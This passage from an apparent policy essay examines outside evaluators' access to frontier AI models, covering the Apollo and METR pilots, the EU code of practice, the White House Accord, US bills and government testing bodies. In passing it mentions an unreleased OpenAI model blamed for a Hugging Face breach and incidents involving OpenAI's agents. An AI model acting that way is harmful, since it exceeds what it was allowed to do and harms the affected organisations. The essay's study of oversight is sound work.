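The dispute also tests Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls an essential part of the pilot. Meinke could warn people about the scope before Apollo had published any findings. Under a strict NDA, the public might have learned about the problem months later or not at all. But Chen's reaction shows that using this right can anger the people who decide on further access. A less prominent evaluator might have complained privately and accepted the smaller scope.

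By early December, none of the four assessors appeared to have published findings from the new pilots. Transluce had just begun its six weeks, and Apollo was still negotiating what it could see.

### What Anthropic has granted

Anthropic's programme started sooner. In September it named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to the headline of an earlier Next Web article that Stan links to, Anthropic was paying the firm and had admitted that this was not how it should work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

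METR's team has six people, the same number as Apollo's team at OpenAI. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic has also given METR's team company hardware and office space, and has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's promise is easier to check than Altman's because it ties METR's access to that of a particular internal team, so METR can ask what that team sees and notice when it receives less.

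Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious or commercial rivals. It therefore wants outsiders to study the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Its stated aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

This approach had already produced a public report by 5 November, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Amodei's September promise concerned reviewers' main findings, so Anthropic could keep it and still show readers little of the evidence behind them.

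Not every evaluator gets METR's terms. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. Anthropic therefore has the most control over new firms, whose independence is least proven. They may well need help avoiding factual errors, but Anthropic could comment on their reports without having to approve them.

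Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to giving at least one evaluator the access an employee has. The two companies are harder to compare on publication, because OpenAI keeps findings about internal-only models out of Transluce's public report, while Anthropic has made heavy use of its right to redact METR's evidence. METR now works with both companies, so its reports may eventually allow a better comparison if it can describe what each company refused to show it and what each redacted.

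## Whether public rules can take these decisions away from developers

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to give outside assessors access, and neither has to renew the arrangement. Legislators could make such access mandatory. The EU has gone furthest towards requiring it, while the US government relied in 2026 mainly on companies' promises.

### When the EU requires an outside tester

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the most serious risks. A code of practice sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET explains that regulators assume a company that follows the code is complying with the Act. Companies that don't sign have to prove in other ways that they comply.

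An early draft called for outside evaluators and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, to test models independently before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. Industry lobbyists replied that the Act allows either internal or external testing, and that outside assessment should stay voluntary. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the final text, still requires outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests, with two exceptions.

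The requirement covers "systemic" risks. Every signatory must examine four of these: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but they conduct that search themselves. A chatbot that misstates eviction law would probably not count as a systemic risk, so this part of the code does little for critics who want affected people to choose the questions.

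The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, find that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks, and know of no other change that could materially increase the risk. This spares developers from repeating a full evaluation after a trivial update, but it also lets them make the comparison themselves.

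The second exception applies when a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but still cannot appoint one. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code also lets developers use lighter tests that need no outside evaluators while a model is in development, though they must carry out the full assessment at least before putting it on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, so the code might not have required an outside evaluator before the attack.

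### What the EU code changes for testers

Developers must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. How much is enough depends largely on the word "appropriate", which the code defines as whatever is suitable and necessary for the purpose, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to three levels of access:

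| Standard in the code | What the evaluator would get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| State of the art | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| More innovative processes | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

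The industry partly controls the lowest standard, because the code defines best practice as what developers accept as best. If all developers gave evaluators very little access, that could count as best practice. However, the code also requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, which would point to the middle level if Charnock and colleagues have matched the terms correctly.

The code also protects evaluators' test questions. Developers may not store or analyse the prompts and answers from an outside evaluation without express permission.

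**Publication.** Evaluators who test a model before release must agree to protect commercially confidential information. The developer attaches any available evaluator reports to the Model Report it sends the AI Office, as far as confidentiality duties allow and provided that the evaluators keep control over publication. That condition stops the developer from using a report without the evaluators' consent, but it does not clearly let them publish if the developer objects.

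Evaluators have firmer rights after release. A developer must give an adequate number of them free access to its most capable released version, to the chain of thought if there is one, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of a finding, except in rare cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the danger. The published excerpts of OpenAI's supplier terms set no such limit.

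**Permission.** Developers may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or make threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. This resembles the safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But developers select the evaluators under criteria that they themselves publish, so someone who tests from an ordinary account without being selected could not safely rely on this protection.

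Developers still decide whether a risk is acceptable, and must not proceed if they conclude it isn't. For the four named risks, they must define measurable tiers in advance and justify them to the AI Office. OpenAI withheld its biological risk thresholds from METR during the gpt-oss review, but signatories must disclose theirs to the AI Office. The Model Report must also explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision, though the public may see only a summary.

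The code does not stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators, but it requires that evaluators have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. This raises the question of whether a fee creates dependence.

The AI Office is working on an answer, and in July 2026 it held a workshop on evaluators whom developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) distinguishes these evaluators from the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the Office showed experts from 19 organisations a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The experts suggested clarifications and criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October and said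 its views might change.

Under a strict rule that counted any fee as financial dependence, Apollo Research could not act as an independent evaluator for a developer that paid it, and an already small field would shrink. A limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one company would exclude fewer organisations.

### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission gained its powers over these developers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict market access, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

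When a journalist asked in September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The developer therefore decides first whether to release a model, but the Commission can overrule that decision.

The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). If the channel covers outside testers, it could help those whose contracts forbid public warnings. The same article quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. To avoid depending on companies for news of their own failures, the EU needs other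 people who will report them sooner.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
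2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three and oversees repairs.

The fourth layer would give evaluators a route to the board, which they requested in their open letter. Apart from that, the developer keeps all five decisions. It must find an outside evaluator, but it chooses which one, what they see, what they are paid and whether to act on the findings. None of the four layers includes a right to publish.

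The companies can also ignore the Accord without legal penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in it and noted that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

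In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, objects that the Accord does not define who may assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, tests them within a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Her objection is sound, even though stricter standards might bring her firm more work. OpenAI has already presented its pilots with four assessors as meeting its commitments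 under the Accord, although Apollo Research considers the access it received too narrow.

### State laws and federal bills

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

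SB 53 requires disclosure, so a developer can comply by reporting honestly that it used no outside evaluators. Its whistleblower rules protect certain employees of the developer, but not the staff of an evaluation organisation. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, thinks other recent state laws, including New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, are making evaluation central to AI regulation.

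Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Anthropic proposed a fourth bill, and none of the four is law.

| Proposal | What it would change |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
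| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The government would place its own evaluators inside AI companies |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

The MONITOR Act would do the most to change who decides whether a model is released, because a developer could no longer release an advanced model on its own judgement. The SAFE AI Act would do more to change evaluators' access to models, because the government would place evaluators inside companies. Private evaluators have reason to be accommodating mainly because they need an invitation to the next test, which government-placed evaluators would not need. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

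The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though the company has promised to rewrite that wording. The three congressional proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. A rule without licences would let new evaluators enter easily, but it would not settle Desai's question of who is qualified.

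### Government testers

A government institute does not need a developer's money, and its staff may know things that no company does. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the US government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing that private companies cannot match. But an institute still needs access to the model, which in Britain and the US it mostly gets by agreement with the developer.

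The UK AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, as the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter pointed out. Developers have let it test their models closely, and it has found serious weaknesses. But its official status has not always meant more time with a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, it was among the evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

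Its US counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In May the centre announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST says the agreements let the centre evaluate models before public release. The Next Web noted that the agreements were voluntary, that companies could withdraw at any time, and that no statute required evaluation before release.

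The centre's own position was also weak. Claims Journal (2026) reported in May that Congress had not yet established it in law. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to direct it, had lost the job within days of starting.

Another part of the government tests for cyberattack skills. Under Executive Order 14409, security agencies set a classified threshold and ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to any model that meets it before "trusted partners" receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting models (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Secrecy about attack methods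 is reasonable, but here it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test is any good.

A government can force a model off the market even when testing is voluntary. The US imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, and Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. However, no statute entitled the government to examine a model before its release.

### A clearinghouse for evaluators

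The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would stand between developers and evaluators. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and oversee them, whereas the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreaks would grade individual findings. Developers that joined would pay fees to support the system, including firms new to the field, and the federal body would assign an auditor to each audit.

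Suppose a developer wants an audit of a new model's defences against biological misuse. Today it might approach three firms and hire the one that asks for the least access. Under the clearinghouse, it would request the audit and be assigned an accredited firm. That firm could write a critical report without losing its next assignment, because the developer would not decide who gets the work.

The plan resembles Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund, but adds accreditation and government oversight. The Federation prefers accredited private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made independent federal agencies more exposed to political influence. But the clearinghouse in its plan would also be a federal body and would need protection from the same influence.

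Joining would also be optional, so a developer that expected a strict auditor could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law made accreditation valuable. As with the pooled fund, an assigned auditor would still need rights of access and publication.

### Objections to binding rules

Binding rules may demand more evaluators than exist. Six companies have promised to hire an external auditor by the same date, but Brundage and colleagues counted only a few specialised private evaluators. If the law requires an audit and qualified firms are scarce, companies may hire poor ones. The EU avoids this by excusing developers that cannot find an evaluator, but that also gives developers a reason not to search hard.

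Guaranteed work would attract more people. Regulators could start with the most dangerous models and extend the requirement as the field grew. The UK institute has shown that a government can recruit quickly. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter credit the institute with hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching people directly and paying far more than government usually does. The chairs wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

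Capture is a harder problem. The word usually describes a regulator that comes to serve the companies it regulates, but a government can also make its own testers serve its political aims. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI had been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. An administration could welcome reassuring results if it wants American companies to move fast, or alarming ones if it is in a dispute with a particular company.

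The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards for frontier models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers, but they depend on the government. A better safeguard would be for private evaluators to test the same models and have their own right to publish, so that both a company and an administration would have to explain results they disliked.

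Companies also worry about delay. Under the EU code, a developer might run a public call for evaluators for 20 business days and then allow 20 more for testing. Those eight weeks are a long time when rivals release new models every few months. But the developer can look for evaluators while still training the model, and outsiders can test earlier checkpoints. Charnock and colleagues add that standard terms would save time spent negotiating each contract, and that a company could appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation. Some delay would remain, but it is probably worth accepting for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

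Finally, legislators may lock in rules before anyone knows how to test these systems well. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold covered a handful of models when the law passed, but the chairs of the safety chapter warned that it could cover hundreds within a few years. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, and they recommended regular updates, for instance every two years, and emergency changes in rare cases.

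This objection is strongest against a law that names a particular test or passing score. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not get a measurement of the model's abilities that it trusted, so a legal limit based on that measurement would have been nearly meaningless. Rules about who may see a model, how long they have and whether they may publish depend much less on the state of the science. Such rules could also improve the science, because researchers cannot correct a bad test if they never see how it was done.
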